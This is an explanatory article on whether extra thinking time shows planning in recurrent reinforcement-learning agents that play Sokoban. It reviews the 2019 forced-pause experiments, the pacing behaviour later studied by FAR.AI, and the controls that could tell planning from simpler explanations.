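# Gains from extra thinking time as a test of planning in trained agents

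## What the thinking-time test is meant to show

The thinking-time test checks whether a trained artificial agent plans, judging from its behavior. After training is finished, an experimenter gives the agent extra computation before it acts, but no new information, and records whether it does better. If it does, the usual interpretation is that the agent used the extra time to work out where its actions would lead. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tried this on agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban and found an improvement of about 5% on medium-difficulty levels when they forced the agents to wait before moving.

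The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its policy (the rule that turns what it has observed into an action) so that later rewards are higher. The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody specifies how it should choose. So when such a network plays a hard puzzle well, it is unclear whether it looks ahead or relies on many learned reactions to patterns on the board. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, say this matters for safety because a network that pursues goals through internal reasoning may have learned goals that differ from its training objective, and understanding how it plans could help people detect or correct that.

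### Planning, plans and models

The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* counts as a model of the environment whatever lets an agent predict the results of what it does. The model takes a state and an action, and returns a next state and a reward. An internal model is learned information inside an agent about how actions change the environment, in a form the agent's computation can use.

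In decision-time planning, an agent chooses its present action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible future actions when it has to act. Background planning uses a model only during training, to improve stored values or a stored policy that the agent then looks up when it acts. In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) describe decision-time planning as a computation that outputs only one action for the current state, often with value estimates that the agent then discards. MuZero, a game-playing system that runs a tree search over a learned model before each move, is a standard example of decision-time planning, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it as one.

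Extra thinking time can only reveal computation that happens when the agent chooses a move. Dyna-Q, a classic background planner, keeps a table of how good each action is in each state and improves it with imagined moves between real ones. Once the table is frozen, a longer pause before a move changes nothing, because the lookup returns the same entry every time.

A plan is a represented sequence of future actions. Search is generating several full or partial plans, evaluating them and selecting one. Taufeeque and colleagues separate the two because earlier work had said that a network "plans" without defining the term precisely. An agent can have a plan without searching, for instance if it recognises the type of level and produces a single route.

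### Why "model-free" settles little

In model-based training, the agent learns a model from experience and then plans with it. In model-free training, experience goes straight into improving the policy and its value estimates, and no separate component learns to predict the next state. The Sokoban agents of Guez and colleagues had model-free training. At each step *t* their network outputs a probability π for every action and an estimate *v* of the reward still to come. Training then moves the policy's weights θ along

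(g_t − v_θ(h_t)) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

where h_t is the history of observations, a_t the action taken and g_t an estimate of the return that followed. If things went better than the network expected, the bracket is positive and the action becomes more likely. If they went worse, it becomes less likely. Nothing in the expression compares a predicted board with the board that actually came next.

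A network trained this way may still have a model, because "model-free" describes only the training signal and the list of parts. The weights can hold whatever helps to earn reward, and knowing what a push will do to a box plainly helps. Guez and colleagues argue that a flexible enough recurrent network, meaning one that carries an internal state from step to step, can in principle learn its own algorithm for approximate planning. But it may not learn one, since training does not favor planning if reacting well to patterns earns the same reward.

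Definitions that demand an explicit world model are of little use here, because a model-free agent fails them before anyone has looked inside. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the demand with three conditions:

1. The agent forms plans.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence it when it acts.

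The second condition is looser than an older definition, which would require the agent to query a world model. The agent must still predict consequences, but it can use any method. The other conditions still matter, because a network might predict consequences well without ever putting together a sequence of actions, or it might hold a readable plan that has no effect on what it does.

It is debatable how much of an internal model the second condition requires. An agent needs some learned information about pushing to predict that a push will leave a box stuck, so an agent that meets the condition has an internal model in the wide sense given above. But that information might cover only a few outcomes that matter for play, whereas a textbook model returns a next state for any action.

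Guez and colleagues looked for planning in an agent's behaviour instead of defining it by mechanism. They asked whether a definition should rule out a deep network trained to emulate a planner almost perfectly. A planning agent, in their view, should generalise across a huge space of layouts, learn from fairly little data, and make good use of extra thinking time. These criteria may be enough for someone who only wants a capable agent. But whether the agent consults an internal model is a question about mechanism, and better performance after a pause is only a clue to the answer.

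### Sokoban

Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper") takes place on a grid of walls and floor. The player moves up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box occupies the square beyond it. The player cannot pull boxes. The player wins the level when every box is on a target.

The player cannot pull boxes, so many pushes are irreversible. A box pushed into a corner, for example, stays there for good. A single push can make a level unsolvable long before the player notices. The game is also PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that no known method solves every level in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the board.

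Here is a small level that the obvious first push makes unsolvable. It follows a design Bush and colleagues used for some of their test levels. `#` is a wall, `@` the player, `$` a box and `.` a target.

```
#########
#   #####
#   #####
# @$. $.#
#   #####
#########
```

The player stands next to a box, and one step to the right would push it onto a target. But the target is at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box further in must be pushed from its left side. With the first box in the corridor, the player can never reach that side. Pushing the first box deeper does not help, because it soon hits the second and the player cannot push two at once.

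The way to solve it is to walk around below the first box and push it up, out of the way. The player then enters the corridor, pushes the second box onto its target, comes back, pushes the first box down again from above and finally pushes it right. That takes 17 moves, four of them pushes. (Pushing the first box down at the start is no good either, as it ends up in a corner.)

The rewards make the mistake more attractive. Guez and colleagues gave their agents 1 for getting a box onto a target, −1 for taking one off, 10 for completing the level and −0.01 for every step, with a limit of 120 steps. The fatal push earns 1 immediately, but if the player then keeps moving until the step limit, the total is 1 − 1.20 = −0.20. The full solution earns 2 + 10 − 0.17 = 11.83, but its first push earns nothing. An agent that habitually pushes boxes onto nearby targets will do well on many levels but fail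 this one. An agent that predicts a few moves ahead can avoid the trap, if it has time to predict that far before it moves.

Most of the experiments use a public collection called Boxoban, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018), in *boxoban levels*, released for this line of work. Every level is a 10×10 board with four boxes and four targets. The outer squares are always wall, so the playable area is 8×8. There are three sets:

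| Set | Levels | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 for training, 100,000 for validation, 1,000 for testing | Straight from a level generator |
| Medium | 450,000 for training, 50,000 for validation | New levels that a fairly weak agent failed in ten attempts |
| Hard | 3,332 | Medium-type levels that a stronger agent also failed in ten attempts |

Levels are therefore labelled "medium" or "hard" because particular networks failed to solve them, which does not necessarily mean that they need long solutions or are hard for a person. The weak agent used to select the medium levels had its memory reset at every time step, so it could not carry any computation over from one step to the next. It still solved about 95% of the easy levels. Carried-over computation presumably helps more often on the levels it failed than on the average level, and a pause at the start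 gives an agent more computation to carry over. The gain from extra thinking time may well be larger on the medium set than on Sokoban levels in general.

### The test as an inference

In a thinking step, the agent receives the same observation again and its action has no effect. The thinking-time gain is the change in performance when a trained agent gets extra computation but no new information. Sokoban suits the test because the whole board is visible from the start, so if the agent plays better after waiting, the improvement must come from the extra computation.

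A planner should improve with more time, since it can look further ahead or check more alternatives. This agent does improve, so the argument is that it probably plans. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls the gain "highly suggestive of planning". Bush and colleagues are more reserved, saying that such behaviour only partially answers the question of whether an agent plans, since other mechanisms might produce it.

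As a piece of deductive logic the argument is invalid, because things other than planners might improve too. As evidence it can still be worth a lot or very little, and Bayes' rule shows what this depends on:

P(planner | gain) = P(gain | planner) × P(planner) / [P(gain | planner) × P(planner) + P(gain | non-planner) × P(non-planner)]

Suppose that P(planner) = 0.5 before the test, and that 80% of planners and 60% of non-planners gain from extra time. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured such rates. The probability that an agent that gains from extra time is a planner is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, which is only slightly higher than before the test.

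A more specific sign would be, for example, a route for the boxes that researchers can read out of the network and that gets more accurate while the agent waits. If this sign appears in 60% of planners and 10% of non-planners, seeing it puts the probability that the agent is a planner at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. The sign is less common among planners than the gain is, but it is much better evidence because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the rate among planners to the rate among non-planners. That ratio is 6 for the specific sign and about 1.3 for the gain.

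The main question, then, is how often agents without an internal model gain from extra time. They could do so often, for two reasons. First, many networks work by iterative refinement, which means repeatedly applying the same update to an internal state so that the answer read from it improves. Such refinement may or may not involve a model. Second, a network that passes information mainly between neighbouring squares needs several rounds before one side of the board can affect a decision on the other, so extra rounds could help it whatever it is computing.

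### Two ways for the test to mislead

An agent with no model can also improve with extra thinking time, because its internal state needed a few more updates to settle, and an observer can mistake this for foresight. How serious this problem is depends on how often non-planners show such a gain, which is the second rate in the Bayes calculation. An experiment that only counts solved levels cannot estimate that rate.

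The test can also miss a model that an agent has. The agent may finish all its useful lookahead within its normal computation, so that a pause adds nothing, or looking further may make its performance worse. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) points to contradictory results from agents with explicit models. In some settings, long simulated sequences hurt performance because small errors in the model compound, while in others performance keeps rising as the search goes deeper. So only some planners improve with more time. With the illustrative rates above, an agent that shows no gain still has a 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%, chance of being a planner.

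## Forced pauses in Sokoban: the 2019 experiment

Guez and colleagues called their approach behaviourist because they looked for foresight, the effect of planning, rather than for an explicit look-ahead mechanism. Their three criteria were generalisation, learning from little data and good use of extra time, and they tested the last by forcing agents to pause.

### What the three criteria measure

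Each criterion rests on an intuition about planning. There are far too many Sokoban levels for a network to learn each one separately, but a planner can work out the consequences of its moves in whatever level it faces. The usual argument about data is that an agent that learns the rules of chess should need fewer examples than one that learns the value of every position, because the rules are easier to learn. Extra time should help most where a wrong move can't be undone.

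Guez and colleagues' network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), generalised well and used data efficiently. When trained only on levels with four boxes, the larger version, DRC(3,3), had a success rate that fell by 3.5% on levels with seven, compared with 18.5% for the smaller DRC(1,1). When both had only 10,000 training levels instead of 900,000, the gap in performance between training levels and new ones was 6.5% for the larger network and 33.5% for the smaller.

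They also compared it with other networks on unfiltered levels that none of them had seen in training:

| Network | Design | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, state laid out like the board | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep, no memory between time steps | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Convolutional, no memory between time steps | 25% | 92% |
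| I2A | Simulates futures with an explicit learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Recurrent, state is a flat list of numbers | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Shaped like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Shaped like a dynamic-programming planner | 12% | 56% |

These scores make generalisation and fast learning look like poor signs of an internal model. The ResNet carries nothing over from one time step to the next, yet it solves 96% of new levels. I2A has an explicit model of the game but learned far more slowly than the DRC, which has none. Having to learn its model during the same training run may have held I2A back, since its inventors had reported 90% with a model trained in advance. A gain from extra time at least reflects what the agent does when it chooses a move, so the case for planning depends more on that result.

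### How the network computes a move

The agent sees the board as an 80×80 colour image, with 8×8 pixels for each square. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns the image into a 10×10 grid with 32 numbers at each position. A convolutional layer computes each position's new numbers from a small patch around it, using the same weights everywhere, so the grid keeps the layout of the board. This grid at time step *t* is written i_t.

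The core of the network is a stack of D ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a memory *c* and an output *h*, and in a ConvLSTM both are grids. At each update, three gates control how much old memory the layer keeps (F), how much new content it writes (I) and how much of the result it passes on (O):

c_new = F ⊙ c_old + I ⊙ tanh(new content)

h_new = O ⊙ tanh(c_new)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The layer computes the gates and the new content with 3×3 convolutions over the encoded board, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer instead receives the top layer's output from the previous update.

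One pass through the whole stack is a tick. If s is the state of all the layers together and f is one tick, the network makes N ticks at each time step:

s_t = f(f(… f(s_{t−1}, i_t) …, i_t), i_t)

with f applied N times. The weights differ from layer to layer but stay the same from tick to tick. DRC(3,3) therefore has three layers and makes three ticks before every action, while DRC(1,1) has one layer and makes one tick.

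The network also has a shortcut called pool-and-inject. For each of a layer's 32 channels, it takes the maximum and the average over the whole board, mixes them with learned weights and supplies the result to every position at the next tick. This lets a fact such as "some box is stuck" reach the whole board at once, though the summary does not directly show which box. Networks without the shortcut learned more slowly at first but ended up equally good.

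After the last tick, the network combines the top layer's output with the encoded board, flattens everything into one list and feeds it through a layer of 256 units. It then outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the reward to come. The network is trained with an actor-critic algorithm, in which the action probabilities (the policy) are the actor and the reward estimate (the value) is the critic. The algorithm carries error signals back through 20 time steps, which is 60 ticks in DRC(3,3). Training can therefore teach the network to start a computation at one time step and use the result several steps later, if that earns reward.

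### The pause and the gain

For the pause test, Guez and colleagues took networks trained on unfiltered levels and tested them on medium ones. The choice of levels matters because an agent that already solves 99% of unfiltered levels has almost no room to improve on them. At the start of each episode, they forced up to 10 thinking steps by overriding the policy with no-ops, which are actions without effect. DRC(3,3) runs 3 ticks before its first real move with no pause, and 33 with ten no-ops.

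"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" reports tests of five networks on the same 5,000 Sokoban levels. Forced pauses improved the performance of the DRC networks by about 5%, while a plain LSTM showed no such improvement.

The 5% almost certainly means percentage points, since the axis of their graph is labelled "+% level solved". A later replication, *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), supports that reading. Their DRC(3,3) solved 81.3% of levels, up 4.7 points from 76.6%, and they put the original effect at 4.5 points. In relative terms, their agent solved 6% more levels and failed on 20% fewer.

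The 4.5-point gain is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of levels. If a network solves about 77% of 5,000 levels, the standard error of that figure is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 5,000), or 0.6 points. The difference between two such figures has a standard error of about 0.8 points, or less when both come from the same levels, so the gain is more than five times its standard error.

The agent benefits from waiting but had not learned to wait, which could be sensible behavior under its training objective. The Sokoban environment of Guez and colleagues has five actions, presumably the four moves and the no-op, so waiting was probably available throughout training. But training discounts future reward by a factor of 0.97 per step, so six steps of waiting multiply all later reward by 0.97⁶, or about 0.83. Losing 17% of the discounted reward to solve 6% more levels is not worthwhile, even before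 counting the penalty for each step. Waiting would be even less worthwhile on the easier training levels, where there is less to gain.

Guez and colleagues reported the test under the heading of iterative computation and concluded that the network refines its strategy through a series of identical steps, which they called an essential property of a planning algorithm. The experiment supports the part about refinement well. In their discussion they went further and suggested that the networks learn an algorithm for approximate planning. The pause test alone is not enough to support this, because a network that predicts nothing could gain from a pause in at least three ways.

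### Settling from the starting state

At the start of an episode, the recurrent state holds initial values unrelated to the level. Most of the agent's moves during training come after many updates to the state, so the output layers may simply work better on states that have been updated many times. The first few moves of an episode would then be unusually bad, and in Sokoban a single bad push can lose the level.

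Suppose each time step halves the distance between the agent's current internal state and the one it would eventually settle into. Half the distance is left after the one ordinary step before the first move, and less than 1% is left after six extra steps. A purely reactive agent would play better after this pause, and nearly all of its gain would come within the first few steps. The replication found roughly this pattern, with success peaking at six extra steps.

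However, an agent whose gains level off early may still be planning, because it may finish its plan in six steps and have no use for more. Explicit search programs can often benefit from far more time. On the hard levels, a tree search guided by a DRC(1,1) solved 94% in 10 hours, while a large DRC(9,1) playing directly solved 80% in under 48 minutes. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but it suggests that extra computation stops helping the DRC long before it would stop helping a systematic search.

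A good control would run the network for six steps on one board to warm up its state, then swap in a different board for the test and let the agent move immediately. Most of the gain should remain if it comes from the state leaving its starting values, and it should disappear if it comes from computation about the particular level. However, information left over from the first board could mislead the agent and hide a real warm-up benefit. Starting from a state averaged over many levels would reduce that problem.

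Another control is to pause the agent mid-episode, just before an important push. By then its internal state has moved away from its starting values, so a gain cannot be explained by the state settling after the start. Guez and colleagues paused their agents only at the start. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues later found that mid-episode pauses could often replace the agent's own detours, which suggests that extra updates are useful there too.

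### Spread across the board

A network built from small convolutions also needs time to connect distant parts of the board. A 3×3 convolution carries information one square in any direction. DRC(3,3) applies three layers in sequence at each of three ticks, so information can travel at most 3 × 3 = 9 squares per time step, compared with one in DRC(1,1).

Suppose the network extends a path one square at a time, and the path is 30 squares long. DRC(3,3) covers 9 squares per step, so it needs at least 4 steps, while DRC(1,1) needs 30. One of those steps is the ordinary one before the first move, so the pause would have to be at least 3 steps for DRC(3,3) and 29 for DRC(1,1).

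These minimum times apply to work that the network does square by square, and leave out the encoder and the pooling shortcut. Each position in the encoded grid already draws on a patch 20 pixels (two and a half squares) wide, which gives the network a small head start. Pooling carries summaries across the whole board in one tick. The output layer also receives all positions at once, so it can combine information from distant squares directly. But it has separate weights for each position, so it would have to learn a pattern again for every place where the pattern can occur.

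Distance alone cannot limit DRC(3,3). The playable area is 8×8 and convolutions also reach diagonally, so no two squares are more than seven steps apart. Even without a pause, the network covers nine steps before its first move. Following a route that winds around walls can still take time.

Whether following a route counts as planning depends on what the network follows. A network could mark the player's square and then, at every update, mark all floor squares next to a marked one. After *n* updates it would have marked every square the player can reach in *n* steps without pushing a box. It would not compare plans or choose a sequence of actions. But its marking rule would encode that the player can cross floor but not walls, which is a small piece of an internal model in the wide sense. Another network could use its extra updates to recognise larger and larger shapes on the board without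 representing what any action does. A reader's comment on *Pacing Outside the Box* raises this possibility, suggesting that the extra steps might amount to a deeper feedforward network that extracts more complex features from the current board. In DRC(3,3), ten extra steps do raise the number of convolutional layers applied in sequence from 9 to 99.

Comparing the two DRC sizes partly tests whether reach explains the gains. The longest pause, ten extra steps, extends the reach of DRC(1,1) to 11 squares. DRC(3,3) has a reach of 9 squares with no pause, so if reach were all that mattered, it should already have most of the benefit that DRC(1,1) gets from the longest pause, but it still gained from pausing. Perhaps the levels on which it gained had longer routes, or its extra updates did something other than extend a path. The comparison cannot settle this, because DRC(3,3) also plays better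 and fails on different levels.

Test levels could separate the effect of distance from that of difficulty. Another reader of the same post proposed lengthening a hallway, which adds steps to the solution but no new decisions. If the pause needed to solve a level grows with the hallway, the likely bottleneck is how fast information spreads across the board. If it grows with the number of boxes that can block one another, at a fixed path length, the network is more likely to be working out the consequences of moves. Another test could use networks trained without pool-and-inject, which should gain more from a pause than the standard ones if information about the whole board is slow to arrive.

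### Less random moves

During training, the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, so it sometimes makes a move with a low probability. If the probabilities are more evenly spread just after the start, a pause could help by making them sharper, even if the most probable move stays the same.

This effect could be small and still produce the whole gain. Suppose an agent solves 76.6% of levels and, at each of its first five moves, has a 1.2% chance of a random slip that ruins the level. If a pause removed those slips and changed nothing else, success would rise to 0.766 / 0.988⁵, or 81.4%, without any better planning.

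The 2019 test may well have included such randomness. When Guez and colleagues chose the medium levels, they gave the filtering agent ten attempts at each, which makes sense only if its moves varied between attempts. If they ran the pause test the same way, some of the gain could come from fewer random mistakes.

In the replication by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, the agent with six extra steps solved 6.87% of levels that it had failed without a pause and failed 2.23% that it had solved. If the pause had only changed which levels the agent solved by chance, the two figures would be about equal. The excess of new solutions is therefore real, but it could come from sharper probabilities as easily as from better choices.

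This explanation is the easiest of the three to test. The experimenter makes the agent always take its most probable action, both with and without the pause. Any gain that remains must come from a change in which action the agent prefers. Running every level many times without a pause would also help. If the agent already solved the "newly solved" levels in, say, half its attempts, sharper choices alone could explain the gain. A level that it never solved in a hundred attempts but always solves after a pause would be much harder to explain that way.

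Even a changed preference would not rule out the settling and spread explanations. An experiment would have to combine three controls by removing the random choice, warming up the state on another board, and varying path length separately from the number of traps. A gain that remained under all three would depend on the particular level and on more than distance, but it would still not show that the agent has an internal model.

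### Why the LSTM is a weak control

The plain LSTM was the only network in the pause test that did not gain from the extra time. Like the others, it starts each episode from a fixed state and samples its actions from probabilities. Its result therefore seems to count against settling and noise as explanations for the other networks' gains, since either should help any recurrent agent.

The LSTM plays much worse than the DRC. LSTM(3,3) solved only 74% of the unfiltered levels, and for the pause test Guez and colleagues used the smaller LSTM(1,1), which has one layer and runs for one tick. The medium levels are harder than the unfiltered ones. An agent that misunderstands most of them may ruin a level in many ways, and a slightly better start will rarely save it. The LSTM also compresses the entire board into 200 numbers before its recurrent layer. If that step loses the exact position of a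 box, extra time on the same image may not recover it.

The spread explanation also predicts the LSTM's result. The LSTM's layers are fully connected, so every part of the compressed board can affect every unit in a single update, and extra time for information to spread should not help. The contrast with the DRC is therefore compatible both with planning in the DRC and with convolutions that spread information slowly.

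The comparison shows, as intended, that not every recurrent network gains from a pause. It provides little evidence about how often a competent network without an internal model would gain. A fairer comparison would match the agents on skill, for example by using a DRC from early in training that solves the same share of medium levels as the LSTM. If this weak DRC gained from a pause and the LSTM did not, poor play could no longer explain the difference, though the layout of the state still could.

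## The Sokoban agent that walks in circles before acting

Taufeeque and colleagues, a team based mainly at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, trained their own DRC(3,3) agent on Sokoban and noticed that it occasionally walks in a small loop back to the same square without touching a box. They call this pacing. They argue that the agent learned to pace, even though every step costs reward, to give itself more computation before it commits to a push. They first posted the work in 2024 and revised it in May 2025. The replication by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, which supplied several figures above, is an earlier account of the same project.

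### The replication

The network has 1.29 million weights. The team trained it for 2 billion steps on the 900,000 unfiltered levels with IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. They followed the 2019 set-up closely, but drew each square of the board as a single coloured pixel and subtracted 0.1 from the reward at each step. The agent has no action for waiting. The trained agent solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of medium ones. A ResNet with more than twice as many weights solved 97.9% and 59.4%.

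The gain on medium levels, 4.7 points with six thinking steps, was slightly smaller with 16. The pause also changed how the agent played many levels that it could solve anyway:

| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with the pause | 6.87% |
| Solved only without the pause | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, higher return with the pause | 18.98% |
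| Solved both times, same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, lower return with the pause | 5.26% |
| Failed both times | 16.50% |

These returns evidently exclude the penalty for the thinking steps. If they included it, every paused run would start 0.6 behind, and half the levels could hardly show the same return with and without the pause.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe three levels. In one, the agent without a pause starts by pushing a box one square to the right. Later, while pushing a second box to its target, it blocks the way for a third, and the level becomes unsolvable. After a pause, the agent delivers the second box first, which leaves room for the others.

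In another level, the unpaused agent walks up and down between the same few squares before it pushes anything. The paused agent goes straight to the first box and finishes sooner.

In the last example, by contrast, pausing makes the agent take longer. Without a pause, it pushes one box part of the way, puts two others on their targets, and finishes the remaining two on its way back. After a pause, it starts with a different box and has to backtrack for the rest.

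The pause made the result worse on about 7.5% of levels, counting both new failures and lower returns. A search program that evaluates plans correctly and keeps the best one found so far would never do worse with more time. Random action choices may explain some of these cases. If they don't explain most of them, the network either evaluates plans badly or sometimes replaces a good plan with a worse one.

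### Greedy pushes and long solutions

Many failures without a pause involve the agent pushing a box onto a target too soon. On levels that the agent solves only when given six thinking steps, it gets its first box onto a target about four steps earlier without the pause than with it. *Pacing Outside the Box* reports that, on these levels, the paused agent places the first three boxes later but the fourth sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the step penalty and discounting encourage the agent to rush.

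They explain the gain by saying that extra time lets the agent find a solution whose reward comes later. Part of the effect could come simply from avoiding a disastrous move at the start. But even the unpaused agent takes more than six steps on average to get its first box onto a target, so they think many of the bad choices come later. This is also some evidence against the idea that the agent only needs to leave its starting state, since the network has already made more than six steps' worth of updates by the time the first box is in place. It is not decisive, because the push that ruins a level can come well before any box reaches a target.

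Selecting levels where the unpaused agent failed creates another problem, because failed runs may tend to contain hasty pushes whatever caused the failure. The 2.23% of levels that the agent solved only without a pause would make a useful comparison. If the paused agent makes hasty pushes on those levels, such pushes are a mark of failed runs in general, and the four-step difference is weaker evidence of what thinking time does.

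Levels that need more thinking steps also tend to have longer optimal solutions. The team found those solutions with A*, a standard search program that keeps extending whichever partial solution looks shortest. It estimates the total length from the moves made so far and the distance from each box to its nearest target. The number of positions A* expanded, a rough measure of how many alternatives a level offers, did not correlate with the thinking time the network needed.

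That combination fits a network that builds one long route piece by piece better than it fits one that works through many alternatives. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the same team's later study of the network's weights, supports this. The team found that stored paths grow by only a few squares per tick, so a long path needs more ticks even if the level offers no difficult choices. However, a level that forces A* to examine thousands of positions may be easy for a network with better rules of thumb, which is how the team interprets the missing correlation.

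The smaller DRC(1,1) also gains from thinking steps, but the levels it needs more of them to solve do not have longer solutions. If the only bottleneck were how far information travels per step, the link between thinking steps and solution length should be stronger in DRC(1,1), where information travels more slowly. The team suggests that this network can plan only over short distances, however many thinking steps it gets.

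They also tried much longer pauses on larger boards. The network's last layers accept only 10×10 boards, so they replaced those layers with a simple rule that combines the next-action signals from all squares. With this change, the network solved 59 of 480 levels larger than 10×10 in both directions. On most collections of levels, two to four thinking steps helped a little and more did not. However, one level required 128 steps, and the network solved another with 0 to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more.

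The level that needed 128 steps is hard to explain by a short warm-up. But it is one success among more than a thousand levels, each tried with several lengths of pause. If the network's internal state keeps drifting during a long pause, the drift will occasionally lead it to solve a level it would otherwise have failed, as well as the reverse.

### How the gain changed during training

Taufeeque and colleagues tested saved copies of the network from different points in training, comparing success with eight thinking steps and with none. Most of the gain from thinking emerged within the first 70 million steps of training, or 3.5% of the run. After that, the gain kept growing on hard levels but slowly faded on medium ones.

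They suggest that the network learned better heuristics for medium levels, including when to act greedily and when to take longer. An agent that has learned to recognise a type of trap no longer has to work it out, so a pause helps less. Hard levels contain more situations that the heuristics do not cover.

But the gain may also have faded because the agent had fewer failures left to fix. Without the pause, it solved 47.9% of medium levels after 100 million steps and 76.6% at the end. At the end, the pause turned about a fifth of the failures into successes, a gain of 4.7 points. Fixing the same fraction at 100 million steps would have added more than 10 points. The gain could therefore have halved even if the pause kept fixing the same share of failures. To tell whether better heuristics or fewer failures explain the decline, one would have to track that share over training.

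The timing of the gain is evidence against one simple explanation, that the network merely plays its first moves badly because of its starting state. Such a network would lose reward on every level, and training had nearly 2 billion steps to correct this, yet the gain on hard levels grew. The explanation could hold only if the bad first moves remained but came to reduce reward only on hard levels.

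### What a loop costs

Because the agent has no waiting action, pacing is one of the few ways it can buy time. (Walking into a wall would be another.)

A two-step loop, one step away and one back, lowers the agent's return by a fair amount. Suppose a level has a 30-step solution, the median length in the training set, and the agent gets boxes onto targets at steps 7, 15, 22 and 30. With the training discount of 0.97 per step, solving the level gives a discounted return from the start of about 4.6, or 4.1 if the agent begins with a two-step loop. Placing three boxes and then moving about until the 120-step limit gives about −1.2.

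On a level that the agent would solve 95% of the time without the loop, its expected reward is about 4.3, and adding the loop lowers that reward even if it guarantees success. On a level that the agent would solve only half the time, the loop is worthwhile if it raises the success rate to a little over 55%. So looping can be a good policy if the agent does it only where it is likely to fail.

Pacing is interesting as evidence because the agent gives up reward to do it, and training could have removed the habit if it did not increase reward overall. In a forced pause, the experimenter adds time without reducing the agent's reward, and the agent may have no tendency to use extra time in normal play.

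Taufeeque and colleagues support the last point with the ResNet, which almost never goes in cycles. It has no memory, so if it returns to a position, it computes the same action probabilities again and may get stuck. They conclude that training was long enough to remove harmful cycles. The comparison is a little unfair, since a cycle can keep the ResNet from solving the level but lowers the DRC's discounted reward by only about half a point. They concede that training would be less certain to remove a behavior that reduces reward moderately than one that reduces it a lot.

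### Tests of whether the pacing is purposeful

The team recorded every cycle the agent made on medium levels, which came to 13,702 after they merged overlapping ones. Most began in the first five steps of a level. The slides for their 2026 conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, give a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3, so a minority begin much later. Early cycles make sense if the agent is using them to get more thinking time, because most of its decisions are still ahead.

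Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles that would have begun in the first five steps. The agent apparently needs to circle less when it has already had time to think. But the pause would also reduce cycles if they were aimless movements by a network that had not yet settled, because the network could settle before the agent moved.

In a more precise experiment, whenever the agent was about to start a cycle of N steps, the team gave it N thinking steps instead. They then compared its next moves with those it had made after the real cycle. In at least 60% of levels, the next 30 moves were identical. A typical solution is that long, so the match often covers most of a level.

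During a loop, the network's input shows the player in several places, whereas during thinking steps the image doesn't change. The two usually lead to the same play, which suggests that the loop matters mainly because it gives the network more updates, not because of where the agent walks. Some of the agreement could come from levels that have only one sensible route. It would help to know how often the moves match when the agent gets only half as many thinking steps as the loop took. If they match just as often, the agent didn't need the full loop.

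The team also checked whether the agent started another cycle soon afterwards. In the N steps after a real cycle, 98.8% of runs contained no further cycle. After N thinking steps, the figure was 82.4%. In the other 17.6% of runs, the agent cycled within the next N steps despite the extra thinking time. The 2024 version of *Pacing Outside the Box* on FAR.AI's website reports the same result as 82.39% of cycles disappearing. The longer paper's wording is more careful, because the measurement covers only N steps and the agent could still pace later.

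In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues let the agent use no-ops that were penalized less than ordinary steps. When the penalty was lower, no-ops replaced steps in cycles roughly one for one. This is the best evidence that the agent walks in cycles to gain time. If the cycles were just clumsy walking, there would be no particular reason for no-ops to replace them this way.

The solve rate also fell from 70% to 60% in this experiment. The penalty for an action can affect an agent only through training, so the experiment compares networks that differ in both training and skill. A weaker agent may pace less or more for reasons unrelated to the penalty. The comparison would be more convincing if the agents solved the same share of levels.

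In the remaining test, the team used probes to read from the network's activations which way each box would later move. They scored the probes with F1, which is high only if the probes find most of the real box moves and raise few false alarms. On hard levels, F1 was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at comparable moments without one. It rose by 0.96 points per step during a cycle, compared with 0.60 outside cycles. On medium levels, the increases were 1.40 and 0.84 points.

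So the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces. The timing is informative because it links pacing to the state of the plan on that particular level. The faster improvement is weaker evidence, because a worse plan has more room to improve. At 51%, the plan is 49 points short of perfect, and a gain of 0.96 points per step closes 2.0% of that gap. At 68%, it is 32 points short, and a gain of 0.60 points closes 1.9%. Relative to the remaining gap, the plan improves at nearly the same speed whether or not the agent is pacing. Pacing helps because it gives the network more steps, and the network does not seem to compute any differently during them.

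### Loops that may be false starts

The agent may also loop because it sets off before its plan is complete, then turns back when the plan changes. In that case, the return trip corrects a premature move rather than giving the agent time to think.

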